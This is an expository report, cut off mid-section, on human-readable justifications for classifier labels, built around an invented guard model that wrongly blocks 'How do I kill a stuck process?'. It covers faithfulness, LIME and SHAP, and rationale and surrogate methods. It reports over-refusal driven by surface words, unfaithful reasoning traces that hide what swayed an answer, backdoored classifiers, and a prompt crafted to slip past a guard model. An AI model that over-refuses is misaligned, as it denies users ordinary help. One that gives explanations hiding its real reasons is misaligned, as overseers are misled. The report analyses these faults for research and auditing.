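# Human-Readable Justifications for Automated Classification Decisions and Their Relation to Model Reasoning

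## What is a justification for a classification decision?

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed set. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applications, hospitals to sort scans, and social networks to decide which posts stay up. Most classifiers used to return a label and perhaps a score. Many now also return a reason, because language models do some of the classifying and can write a reason as easily as a label. In this report, a justification is any human-readable reason offered for a label, whatever its form. It may come from the classifier itself or from a separate program that probes the classifier. When the language model that assigned the label also writes the justification, the result is called a self-explanation.

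People want a justification that individual users can understand and that correctly reflects how the system produced its output. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, lists these as separate principles for explainable AI. They are easy to confuse, but a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

### One label, five justifications

A guard model is a classifier that screens an AI system's prompts or answers against a safety policy. In an invented example, clause 4 of the policy forbids help with killing or injuring people and animals, and clause 7 forbids help with attacks on computer systems. A user types "How do I kill a stuck process on my server?" A process is a running program, and "kill" is the usual name of the command that ends one, so this is an everyday question. The guard model labels the prompt unsafe.

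Real models have made this mistake. *XSTest* (2023), a test suite for exaggerated caution, includes a question about how to "kill a Python process". It attributes refusals of such prompts to lexical overfitting, meaning that the model reacts to a dangerous-looking word and misses the sentence's meaning. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) records a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small chat model, refusing that question on the grounds that it could not help with "illegal or harmful activities".

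A justification of the invented label could take any of these forms:

- An evidence span, which is a stretch of the input marked or quoted as the basis of the label. Here the word "kill" appears in yellow.
- Attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed: "kill" +0.71, "stuck" +0.04, "process" −0.06, "server" −0.09, with positive numbers pushing towards unsafe. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, survey the methods that compute such scores, of which LIME and SHAP are widely used.
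- A sentence that cites the policy: "Unsafe under clause 4: the user asks how to kill."
- A counterfactual, which is a changed version of the input, used to see whether the label changes: "With 'stop' in place of 'kill' it would pass."
- A reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its label: "The user wants to kill something. Clause 4 covers killing. So the prompt is unsafe." Some guard models write one every time.

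Each form gives the reader different information. Highlighting "kill" in yellow doesn't explain why the word counted, and the attributions add the size and direction of its effect but no rule. The policy sentence states a rule, and anyone can spot the error in it. The counterfactual makes a prediction about the classifier that one more query can confirm or refute. Designers also combine these forms. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) has a language model first label a piece of network traffic. In a second pass, where it may not change the label, the model returns verbatim evidence spans, a set of risk categories, and a single edit that should flip the label.

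### Plausibility and faithfulness

The cause of a real classifier's label is usually uncertain, but in the invented case we can stipulate that the word "kill" caused the label. That word appeared mostly in violent prompts in the guard model's training data, and the model now labels almost anything containing it unsafe, including "How do I kill time at the airport?" It labels "How do I stop a stuck process on my server?" safe.

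One justification for this label reads, "The prompt contains the word 'kill'." That is a poor reason to block anyone, but it is a faithful account of how the classifier reached the wrong label. Another reads, "Ending processes is a common step in taking a server offline, so an answer could help an attacker (clause 7)." This sounds like the work of a careful security analyst, but it is false because attacks on servers played no part in the decision.

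*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the field's standard statement of the difference between plausibility, which is how convincing a justification is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what produced the label. Jacovi and Goldberg worried about a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An obviously bad reason would at least put the judge on guard. They argue that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case for that judge.

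They draw two rules from this for evaluating faithfulness. The first is that the evaluation should not use human ratings of an explanation's quality, because people who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. The second is that it should not use the correct label, because wrong decisions have causes just as right ones do. An evaluation that breaks either rule would give "The prompt contains the word 'kill'" a low score, even though it correctly states why the model made its decision.

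A justification can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation simplifies, so it will fail to match the model on some inputs, and Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They ask instead for a way to say when an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. For example, if "stuck" moved the guard model slightly towards unsafe, a justification that mentions only "kill" is incomplete, but the omission would hardly matter to a developer looking for the fault.

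Nobody can read the cause of a label directly off a large model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers must therefore use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. One proxy is simulatability, or how well an observer can predict the model's labels on related inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the principle that a faithful explanation should improve such predictions. For example, someone who has read that "kill" drove the label will correctly predict that "How do I kill the weeds in my garden?" is labelled unsafe, while someone who has read the story about attackers will wrongly expect it to pass.

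Mayne and colleagues found a real case of the second kind. They gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved. The stated principle was respectable and easy to follow, but it led the observers to predict that the model would go straight on again.

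### Groundedness and actionability

A justification is grounded if what it says can be found in the input. "The user threatens to kill a colleague" is ungrounded because the prompt mentions no colleague and contains no threat. Groundedness is the easiest of the properties to check because it requires only the input and the justification. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) check it partly by counting how many content words in a model's short rationale also occur in the input.

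A justification can quote the input accurately and still be irrelevant to the label. Liu and Zou study classifiers with a backdoor. An attacker has tampered with the training data so that a hidden trigger, such as a rare word, forces a label of the attacker's choosing. Such a classifier can quote the input word for word even when the trigger determines the label. They therefore ask separately whether a quotation is genuine and whether it supports the label. They test support by showing the classifier only the quoted words, but neither a genuine quotation nor a supporting one establishes what caused the label.

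A justification can also be ungrounded in the prompt but accurate about the model's reasoning. If the guard model had really treated the prompt as a threat against a colleague, the ungrounded sentence would accurately report that misreading.

A justification is actionable if it lets its reader decide or do something, such as correct an error or appeal. Counterfactuals do this well. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, requires every decision to come with its "pivotal conditions", the smallest changes that would reverse it. If a patient is ineligible because the trial takes only stage IV cancer, then progression to stage IV should make the patient eligible. If the decision stays the same, the stated condition was not pivotal and the reader cannot usefully act on it.

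On the invented case, with "kill" as the known cause, the properties combine like this:

| Justification | Plausible | Faithful | Grounded | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The prompt contains the word 'kill'." | Barely, as a reason to block | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a developer, who can add harmless uses of "kill" to the training data |
| "Ending processes is a common step in taking a server offline, so an answer could help an attacker." | Yes, to many readers | No | Mostly: the process and the server are in the prompt, the attacker is not | No: it sends the developer to the wrong fault |
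| "The user threatens to kill a colleague." | Not to anyone who sees the prompt | No | No | Only as grounds for throwing the label out |
| "With 'stop' in place of 'kill' it would pass." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the user, who can reword the question |

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that actionability depends on faithfulness, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That is right for the developer, who would waste a week on the attacker story, but it seems too strong for a moderator. Given "Unsafe under clause 4: the user asks how to kill", a moderator can reverse the label because clause 4 concerns people and animals, and the user asked about killing a process. The moderator doesn't need to know whether clause 4 influenced the model. The paper comes close to accepting this when it recommends treating self-explanations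 as arguments for people to evaluate.

### Explanatory and causal faithfulness

A reasoning trace comes before the label and may help produce it. This raises two questions, which Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) named in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. Explanatory faithfulness means that the justification gives the factors that drove the label. Causal faithfulness concerns whether the label depends on the text of the reasoning. For Siegel and colleagues, causal faithfulness also requires explanatory faithfulness, but here the term covers only the dependence, so either can hold without the other.

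In the account given by *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), information from the prompt can reach the answer either through the written reasoning or directly. The more information reaches the answer directly, the less the written reasoning affects it.

Suppose the guard model writes, "This request concerns disabling a server. Disabling servers falls under clause 7. Unsafe." An experimenter replaces this trace with a harmless one and the label flips to safe, so the label depended on the trace. The trace is causally faithful, but it fails as an explanation because it never mentions what led the model to write it, the word "kill" in the request.

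Suppose instead that the trace reads, "The prompt contains 'kill', so it is unsafe." The experimenter deletes the trace or replaces it with a paragraph about gardening, and the label is still "unsafe" every time. The trace therefore has no influence on the label, even though it names the right factor.

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) found both patterns in real models. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and kept the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. They then measured the probability the model gave its final answer after each step of the trace. In some small models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, traces that never acknowledged the hint still often led the model towards the hinted answer. In models trained to reason by reinforcement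 learning, such as QwQ-32B, the probability was high from the start and stayed roughly level, even where the trace credited the hint. A rising probability is weaker evidence that the answer depends on the trace than a change in the answer when the trace is edited, and the study used commonsense, analytical and science questions, not safety labels. Still, traces from real models plainly can have one of the two properties without the other.

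Siegel and colleagues give two reasons to measure whether a label depends on the written reasoning separately from whether that reasoning accurately informs a reader. A capable model may not need written reasoning for an easy task, so the reasoning may be accurate even if the label does not depend on it. A model might also come to use words in ways that people do not, so the label could depend on text from which a human reader learns nothing. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) adds that the reasoning should be complete, disclosing every factor critical to the conclusion. A trace that mentions the word "kill" but omits an equally decisive flag on the user's account would not meet this requirement.

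### What "auditable" requires

A justification is auditable when a third party can check the stated reason against the input, the rule and the model's behaviour. Suppose a classifier labels a prompt about how to kill a server process "Unsafe under clause 4: the user asks how to kill." The word "kill" is in the prompt, so the reason matches the input. But clause 4 covers people and animals, so the reason doesn't match the rule, and the auditor can find the error without running the model. The error is harder to catch if the justification says instead that the answer would help attackers. The prompt does mention a process and a server, and clause 7 does forbid help with attacks, so a lenient auditor might accept the reason after checking the input and the rule. Only a test of the model's behaviour exposes the error. When the auditor changes "kill" to "stop" and leaves the rest of the prompt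 alone, the label flips, which shows that it depended on the word "kill".

To make that last check, the auditor needs not just a well-written reason but also the ability to run the same version of the model with the same settings. For this reason, *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) defines auditability through properties such as traceability and replayability, and states that it does not guarantee correctness. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* also calls for consistency, meaning that the same facts receive the same treatment. Checking this requires comparing cases, because a single justification cannot establish consistency, however good it is.

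*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) accepts a model's stated reasons as audit evidence even when the model composed them after the fact. It argues that accountability judges the account an actor offers, not its hidden inner processes. This works well for a company or an official, who can be held to a stated reason in later decisions. But citing clause 7 in one decision does not bind a guard model to follow it in the next. The model's reasons can still help an auditor trace a pattern of output back to the training data, which is how *Follow the Norm* uses them, but they do not replace the check against behaviour.

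### Four readers

Different readers need different things from a justification. A developer wants to know what produced the label and which other prompts will go wrong in the same way, so faithfulness comes first, and even an unpolished table of attributions is useful. A moderator with a queue to clear has to decide whether to uphold the label, and needs to see the rule and the relevant words side by side. A plausible justification can mislead, and the risk depends on who is reading. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a layperson may accept a technical-sounding medical explanation in which a doctor would spot the flaw. Similarly, a moderator who has never run a server may accept the story about attackers, which a system administrator would reject.

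An auditor wants to know whether the stated reasons actually produced the decisions across thousands of cases, and whether similar cases are treated alike. The affected person wants to know why they were blocked and what they can do about it. In some fields, such as credit, the law may entitle them to an answer. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier research in which users contesting automated moderation needed consistent explanations tied to specific policy rules. The user with the stuck process could act on a reference to clause 4 or a suggestion to try "stop", but a notice about illegal or harmful activities would leave them guessing which of their words caused the block.

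## How are justifications produced?

A user whose prompt is blocked can look for the offending word by rewording the prompt and resending it until it passes. Attribution methods do this systematically and turn the changes in the classifier's score into a number for each word. Other methods train a classifier to pick out its evidence before it assigns a label, imitate the classifier with a simpler model that people can read, or have a language model write the reason in sentences. Some methods need only extra queries, while others need a new training run. None of them guarantees that the reader learns the real cause of the label, but several offer narrower guarantees that are still useful.

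### Attribution with LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one label at a time. LIME deletes words at random to make altered versions of the input, gets the classifier's score for each version, and fits a simple model that estimates the score by adding up one number for each word present. Those numbers are the attributions.

Suppose the guard model gives the stuck-process prompt a score of 0.75 for "unsafe" and blocks anything above 0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, this example varies only the words "kill" and "process", which gives four versions of the prompt. The scores are invented.

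| Version | Score for "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| How do I kill a stuck process on my server? | 0.75 |
| How do I kill a stuck ___ on my server? | 0.85 |
| How do I ___ a stuck process on my server? | 0.08 |
| How do I ___ a stuck ___ on my server? | 0.10 |

LIME finds a base score, a number for "kill" and a number for "process" that together come as close as possible to all four scores, with more weight given to versions closer to the original. It minimises Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², where f(z) is the classifier's score for version z, g(z) is the simple model's score, and π(z) is the version's weight. If the full prompt has weight 9, each version with one gap has 3, and the version with two gaps has 1, the best fit is a base of 0.145, +0.69 for "kill" and −0.08 for "process".

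Those three numbers add up to 0.755, slightly more than the true score of 0.75. They don't match exactly because "process" lowers the score by 0.10 when "kill" is present and by only 0.02 when it is absent, while a plain sum uses one number for both cases. The error is tiny with two words, but Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the sampled versions and showing that figure to the user.

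LIME can work with only the classifier's label for each altered version of the input, without its weights or scores, but it needs many queries. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered versions to explain one label from a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one label from an image network took about ten minutes. If the guard model is a large language model, running thousands of queries per label is practical when a developer is investigating a complaint, but hardly for every incoming prompt.

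The method is good at detecting classifiers that are right for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The highest-scoring words for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers, a problem that the accuracy figure didn't reveal. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

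LIME samples altered versions of the input at random, so two runs on the same input can give different attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method "fairly robust to sampling noise", but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook. An auditor can run LIME a few times to see whether the top words change. A more serious limitation is that LIME can only attribute a decision to the features it varies. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no set of image patches can explain. Similarly, a method that only deletes words could not explain a guard model's reaction to word order or the language of the prompt.

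### Attribution with SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a different route to the same kind of sum. SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players according to what each adds. The players here are words and the winnings are the score. A word may add more or less depending on which other words are already there, so the Shapley value averages over all the possibilities:

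φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i, M is the number of words, and v(S) is the score when only the words in S are present. With two words, the fraction is ½ each time. From the table:

- "kill" adds 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 when "process" is absent, and 0.75 − 0.08 = 0.67 when it is present. The average is +0.71.
- "process" adds 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02 when "kill" is absent, and 0.75 − 0.85 = −0.10 when it is present. The average is −0.06.

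Adding the two words' attributions, 0.71 and −0.06, to the score with both words missing, 0.10, gives 0.75, the guard model's score for the full prompt. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy and define two others. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if the classifier changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other words, its attribution does not go down. Lundberg and Lee proved that among methods that explain a score as a sum of attributions, only Shapley values have all three properties. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates the result.

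LIME's usual weights fail local accuracy or consistency. The stray 0.005 above is a small failure of local accuracy. Palikhe and colleagues say that LIME can also fail missingness, but Lundberg and Lee count LIME among the methods that satisfy it. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, fixes these failures by keeping LIME's regression and changing the weights. It gives infinite weight to the full prompt and the prompt with everything missing, so the sum has to match both exactly. For the table above, this again gives +0.71 and −0.06.

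The theorem doesn't specify what it means for a word to be missing. The table used a blank, but a guard model may never have seen a sentence with a blank in it, and its score for one may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary prompts. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average score over everything the missing words might have been, given the words that remain. That average is hard to compute, so in practice people often assume that the words are independent of each other. But after "kill a stuck", the word "process" is far more likely than "banana", and a method that assumes independence will score many sentences that people would be unlikely to write. Each way of filling the gaps produces its own table of scores, and so its own Shapley values, all of which satisfy the three properties. The theorem's guarantee covers only how SHAP divides up the score once someone has chosen what "missing"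 means.

Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation. The ten words of the stuck-process prompt have 1,024 subsets, and a fifty-word prompt has more than a quadrillion. SHAP programs therefore estimate the values from a sample, which introduces noise as it does in LIME. Gradient methods need access to the model's weights, but they avoid most of the queries by measuring how the score responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word. DeepLIFT, which also uses the network's internals, compares the input with a neutral reference input. The user chooses that reference, and so again has to decide what counts as missing.

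Lundberg and Lee also report user studies in which SHAP agreed better with human intuition than competing methods did. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against using human ratings to judge faithfulness, this result supports SHAP's plausibility but not its faithfulness.

### Models that pick their evidence first

An attribution method has to reconstruct, from outside the model, which words mattered. A model can instead be built to classify a text after removing most of its words. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) splits the classifier into two networks. A generator reads the whole text and selects some of the words as the evidence spans, and an encoder produces the output from those words alone.

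The training data has no labels showing which words to select. Lei and colleagues train the two networks together to minimise a loss with three parts: the error in the encoder's output, the number of words selected, and the number of times the selection starts or stops, which favours whole phrases over scattered words. The loss is therefore lowest when the selection is short but still enough to get the answer right.

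They tested this on about 1.5 million beer reviews, in which reviewers also rate aspects such as appearance, smell and palate. For a five-star rating on appearance, the model should select a phrase like "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". In about 1,000 reviews, people had marked the sentences about each aspect. For appearance, 96.3% of the words the model selected came from the marked sentences, against 80.6% for a model that highlights words by attention, a network's internal weighting of its input. For palate, the figures were 80.2% and 65.3%. These figures show that the model's selections largely matched people's. The claim to faithfulness rests on the design, because the encoder receives only the selected words and so cannot use the others.

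But the generator reads the whole prompt. In a guard model built this way, it could become good at recognising dangerous prompts by itself. It could then select "on" from every prompt it classifies as dangerous and "a" from every other one, and the encoder would soon learn that "on" means unsafe. The labels would be accurate, the selections would be short, and the encoder would have relied on "on" alone. The user with the stuck process would see "on" highlighted in yellow and learn nothing, because the generator made the decision and the design does not guarantee anything about how it does so.

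Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that training the generator and the encoder together allows the selection to encode the label. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) notes that such a system can reach unrealistically high performance whether or not the selected features are relevant. To detect this encoding, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, a separate model that learns to estimate the correct label from any subset of the input. Because EVAL-X never trains alongside the generator, it cannot learn a private code with it, and given the single word "on", it can only guess. If the encoder labels accurately from selections that leave EVAL-X guessing, the selections contain a code. Jethani and colleagues use the same kind of independent model in REAL-X, their method for producing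 selections, so that training does not reward a code.

The generator can also mislead the encoder without using a code. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, found that the generator's selection can create a false link between words and labels even when the original data contain none. Suppose the word "server" is equally common in safe and unsafe prompts, but early in training the generator happens to select it mostly from unsafe ones. The encoder receives only the selections, where "server" does go with unsafe, so it learns the link and rewards the generator for selecting the word again. Cleaning the dataset would not help, because the bias comes from the selection.

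A designer who chooses this approach has to train a new classifier and should have an independent model check which words it selects. Readers can be sure that the encoder did not use the unselected words, but this assurance doesn't cover the rest of the classifier. An auditor can't use the approach on a guard model that somebody else has already built.

### Surrogates and prototypes

One way to explain an existing classifier is to train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate it, and then inspect the surrogate. LIME fits a new surrogate for every input. *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) presents ProtoSurE, which fits a single surrogate to a language model's labels across a whole task. ProtoSurE explains each label by comparing sentences in the input with typical sentences, called prototypes.

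ProtoSurE starts from a collection of texts and the labels that the target model gave them. The labels don't have to be correct, because ProtoSurE aims to copy the target model, including its mistakes. An attribution method first scores each word for its effect on the target model's label. ProtoSurE then splits each text into sentences and turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with high-scoring words counting for more. The prototypes start as the centres of clusters of similar sentences, and training then adjusts them. To make a prototype readable, ProtoSurE shows the training sentence closest to it.

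To label a new text, the surrogate measures how similar each sentence is to each prototype, multiplies each similarity by a weight for each possible label, and adds up the results, so a reader can check every step of the sum. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a hotel review. "The room was spotless and the bed was extremely comfortable" has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness. That prototype has a weight of 0.95 for "positive", so the sentence adds 0.87 to the positive score. A sentence about helpful staff adds 0.70 and one about breakfast adds 0.45. The positive total is 2.02, compared with 0.45 for "negative".

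The surrogate, trained on the target's outputs, gave the same label as the target 89.6% of the time on average across four open models and four datasets. Agreement varied widely, with 98.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on hotel reviews but only 70.2% for Llama-3.2-3B on DBPedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries sorted by topic. The surrogate doesn't need much training data. It agreed with Llama-3.1-8B on 96.5% of labels after training on 128 hotel reviews, and on 98.4% after training on 1,024.

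When the surrogate and the target disagree, the surrogate is explaining a label that the target did not give. This is easy to notice, and a careful system would withhold the justification. It is harder to notice when they agree for different reasons. A high agreement rate is little evidence of shared reasons, since two careful readers of hotel reviews would also agree most of the time, even if they looked for different things. Wei and colleagues trained the surrogate with and without the attributions, which are its only information about which words the target relied on. Leaving them out lowered agreement with Llama-3.1-8B from 91.9% to 91.1%, so a surrogate can evidently reproduce the labels almost as well without any information about the target's reasons.

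Wei and colleagues therefore also ran deletion tests, which remove the sentences that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the target's score falls. On the open models, ProtoSurE did better on average than SHAP and three similar methods. It also came first on GPT-4o-mini, whose weights are not public, but its lead was too small to be a reason to prefer it. Removing its top-ranked sentences lowered the score by 0.005, compared with 0.004 for the sentences that GPT-4o-mini itself had identified as important.

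The prototypes themselves could still be useful to people. For the stuck process, a surrogate of the guard model might show that the prompt looked most like "How do I kill my neighbour without getting caught?", and a developer would see the problem at once. Wei and colleagues tried up to 4,000 prototypes and found that using more generally improved the faithfulness scores. A surrogate that large is still a sum, but it has too many prototypes for anyone to look through.

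### Written reasons: which comes first?

A language model can write its reason in ordinary sentences without any extra components. Designers must decide whether it writes the reason before or after the label. The model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece can depend on all the text before it, so whichever of the reason and the label comes first can influence the other.

| Order | The label can depend on | The reason can depend on |
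|---|---|---|
| Label, then reason | The prompt | The prompt and the label |
| Reason, then label | The prompt and the reason | The prompt |
| Both separately, from one reasoning sequence | The prompt and the sequence | The prompt and the sequence |

If the guard model gives its label first, the reason cannot have affected the label. Adding justifications to a running system therefore won't change its decisions, and the operator can save money by generating them only when somebody appeals. But the model then has to write a reason that fits the label, and it can do so without any access to what produced the label, just as it could if somebody else had assigned it. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, say that this order tends to lead models into "fabulating their explanations".

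If the model writes its reason before the label, the reason can influence the label, although the label may still come directly from the prompt. Asking for a reason first can also change the label, so a classifier that does this may behave differently from the one it replaced. In a stricter design, the model writes its reasoning as a small computer program, which is then run to get the answer. This guarantees that the answer follows from the written reasoning. However, the choice of program can still depend on things that the program never mentions, as Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. For example, a guard model could write a valid program that checks for attacks on servers, but choose that check only because it saw the word "kill".

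Cahlik and colleagues tried a third arrangement, in which the model first writes a short reasoning sequence. A command then tells it either to answer or to explain. The model does these in separate runs, each without access to the other's output, so it cannot adjust the answer and explanation to fit each other. They can agree only because they share the same input and reasoning sequence.

Cahlik and colleagues deliberately chose artificial test tasks, training five language models to imitate simple classifiers whose every step they knew. One classifier was a decision tree, which sorted each input by asking seven yes-or-no questions about it. Another was an invented tree for approving mortgages, applied to real applications. Its reasoning sequence might be "1,0,0,0,1", where the last digit is the decision, and the explanation gives the same sequence in words: the loan-to-value ratio is higher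 than 79%, the income is lower than $110,000, and so on, therefore the bank issues the mortgage. The researchers trained each model on 2,000 inputs and tested it on 200 more.

Without the reasoning sequence, the models' explanations for the seven-question tree reached the right class at least 97% of the time, but their answers did no better than a coin toss. The two agreed in only 44% to 51% of cases, so a user would often see a wrong label next to an explanation of the right one. The models could work through the tree only when they had room to write out the steps.

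With the sequence, answers and explanations agreed in at least 99.5% of cases. Answers improved to between 72% and 88% correct, depending on the model, but explanations fell to the same level because a mistake in the sequence now affected both. The less accurate explanations are worse for a reader who wants to know the right class, but they help a reader who wants to know why the system chose its label, because a wrong label now comes with the wrong step that led to it. There was no such loss on the mortgage task, where answers and explanations were both at least 97% correct and always agreed.

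The two runs might have agreed only because they share the same input. To test this, Cahlik and colleagues randomly flipped steps and final decisions in the sequences of one model, Llama 3 8B. Almost all the changes carried over into both the answers and the explanations. The model was mostly copying from the sequence, so the label depended on the reasoning here.

This is good evidence, but it comes from a favorable case. The sequence ended with the final class, which encouraged copying. Cahlik and colleagues had also made the tree themselves, so they could supply the correct intermediate steps during training. No such tree exists for judging whether a prompt is dangerous. The arrangement also guarantees only that the classification and the explanation share a source, so an explanation copied from a sequence that leaves out "kill" will leave it out too.

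### Correcting a written reason

Because a model's written reason may be wrong, some methods try to improve it with outside evidence. Yuan, Sun and colleagues, in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, combine highlights with prose. Their system, G-TEx, first extracts the parts of the input that were critical to the label, because researchers can measure the faithfulness of highlights more directly than that of sentences. An added network layer then encodes these highlights to guide the explanation. In the stuck process example, this should push the explanation towards "kill" and away from attackers. But G-TEx can't do better than the highlights it starts from, and a sentence that mentions the right word is no more faithful if it misstates the word's role, as in "The user asks how to kill, which suggests an attack on the server."

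*FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an explanation and keeps rewriting it until it scores well. The method assumes that if an explanation states what the model relied on, contradicting it should change the answer. The score is the difference between the model's output with and without the contradiction. An earlier version of the paper, *FaithLM* (2024), gives the example of a model that is asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The model answers no, and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. FaithLM then asks again, adding to the question the opposite statement that similar poles pull each other closer. The answer changes to yes, so the explanation gets a high score.

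A second language model writes the explanations. In each round, it receives its earlier attempts with their scores and generates a new explanation intended to score higher. This continues for up to 20 rounds, stopping as soon as a contradiction changes the answer. The 2024 version used GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-2 to explain two much smaller models on commonsense questions and reading comprehension. After 20 rounds, the explanations scored clearly higher than those from two methods that ask a model to explain itself. Chuang and colleagues report that the explanations were also closer to ones written by people, and argue on theoretical grounds that the score is a sound measure of faithfulness.

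The method requires many queries but no access to the model's weights. However, a high score shows only that the model responds to the contradiction, not that it used the original statement. Language models tend to go along with statements in a prompt. In the stuck-process example, the false explanation is that an answer could help an attacker, and its opposite is "An answer could not help an attacker." A guard model that accepts this statement might well change its label to safe, and the false explanation would then get the highest score. The true explanation is that the prompt contains the word "kill". The guard model receives the opposite statement, "The prompt does not contain the word 'kill'", along with a prompt that still contains the word. The label may well stay the same, in which case the true explanation would score zero.

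The magnet question shows the method at its best, because the explanation is a general fact that the model plausibly needed. For classifiers that react to surface features of the input, the score could easily be high for a wrong explanation. Twenty rounds of rewriting make this more likely, because they favor the statement whose opposite is most persuasive. The score also doesn't penalize omissions, since an explanation that gives one real cause can still flip the answer when it leaves out an equally important one. Closeness to human explanations measures plausibility.

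Luo and colleagues try to fix omissions by changing the label. Their method, the removal wrapper, treats the reasons in the model's explanation as complete. A helper model lists the pieces of information in the input, identifies those the explanation gives as reasons, and deletes the rest. The original model then labels the shortened input from scratch, and the user receives the new label and explanation. If the guard model's explanation cites the server and a possible attacker, the helper deletes "kill". The guard model might then receive "How do I deal with a stuck process on my server?" and allow it.

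Luo and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, a user's remark that they like one of the options. For each part of the input, the researchers compared how much changing it affected the answer with how often the explanation credited it. The correlation, which would be 1 if the two agreed perfectly, rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B, both small open models. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion raised the correlation to 0.48 and 0.57, respectively. The explanations also became somewhat more useful to another model that tried to predict the answers, but the margin of error for that improvement extended to zero. Luo and colleagues also report improvements on a second dataset, about social stereotypes.

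According to the paper, the wrapper guarantees that no uncredited information influences the final label if the helper model makes no mistakes and the second explanation credits the same things as the first. Even then, the explanation may cite things that had no influence, because the wrapper removes only what the explanation leaves out.

Deleting what an explanation omits poses a further problem for safety classifiers, because in a prompt written to get past a guard model, the omitted detail may be the dangerous one. Luo and colleagues observe that hidden influences are often things that should not count, such as a candidate's gender in a hiring decision, and in those cases deleting them is an improvement. But a guard model might block a long message about server maintenance that also asks for help breaking into someone else's machine, and cite only the maintenance commands in its explanation.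 The wrapper would then delete the break-in request, and the guard model would label the remaining, harmless message safe. The new explanation might be entirely faithful to the new label, but that label would apply to the shortened message rather than the prompt the user sent.

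## How can one test whether a justification is faithful?

Nobody can directly observe what caused a real classifier's label, so researchers test what else should be true if the justification is faithful. If "kill" caused the guard model's label, deleting it should lower the score for "unsafe". If adding a word changes the label, the new justification should mention that word. Reading the justification should help people predict the model's other labels. A model that can report what caused its label should also be able to edit the prompt to change the label.

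One can test whether a justification is faithful without a full account of what goes on inside the model. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" and has to say why. Suppose it answers "to be helpful", but changes its answer to "to take credit" when the sentence says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. Many unknown things shaped both answers, but the two inputs differ only in the word "secretly", so that word caused the change. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention it.

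### Deleting the evidence

The simplest test removes the words that a justification cites. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the supporting evidence, define two scores:

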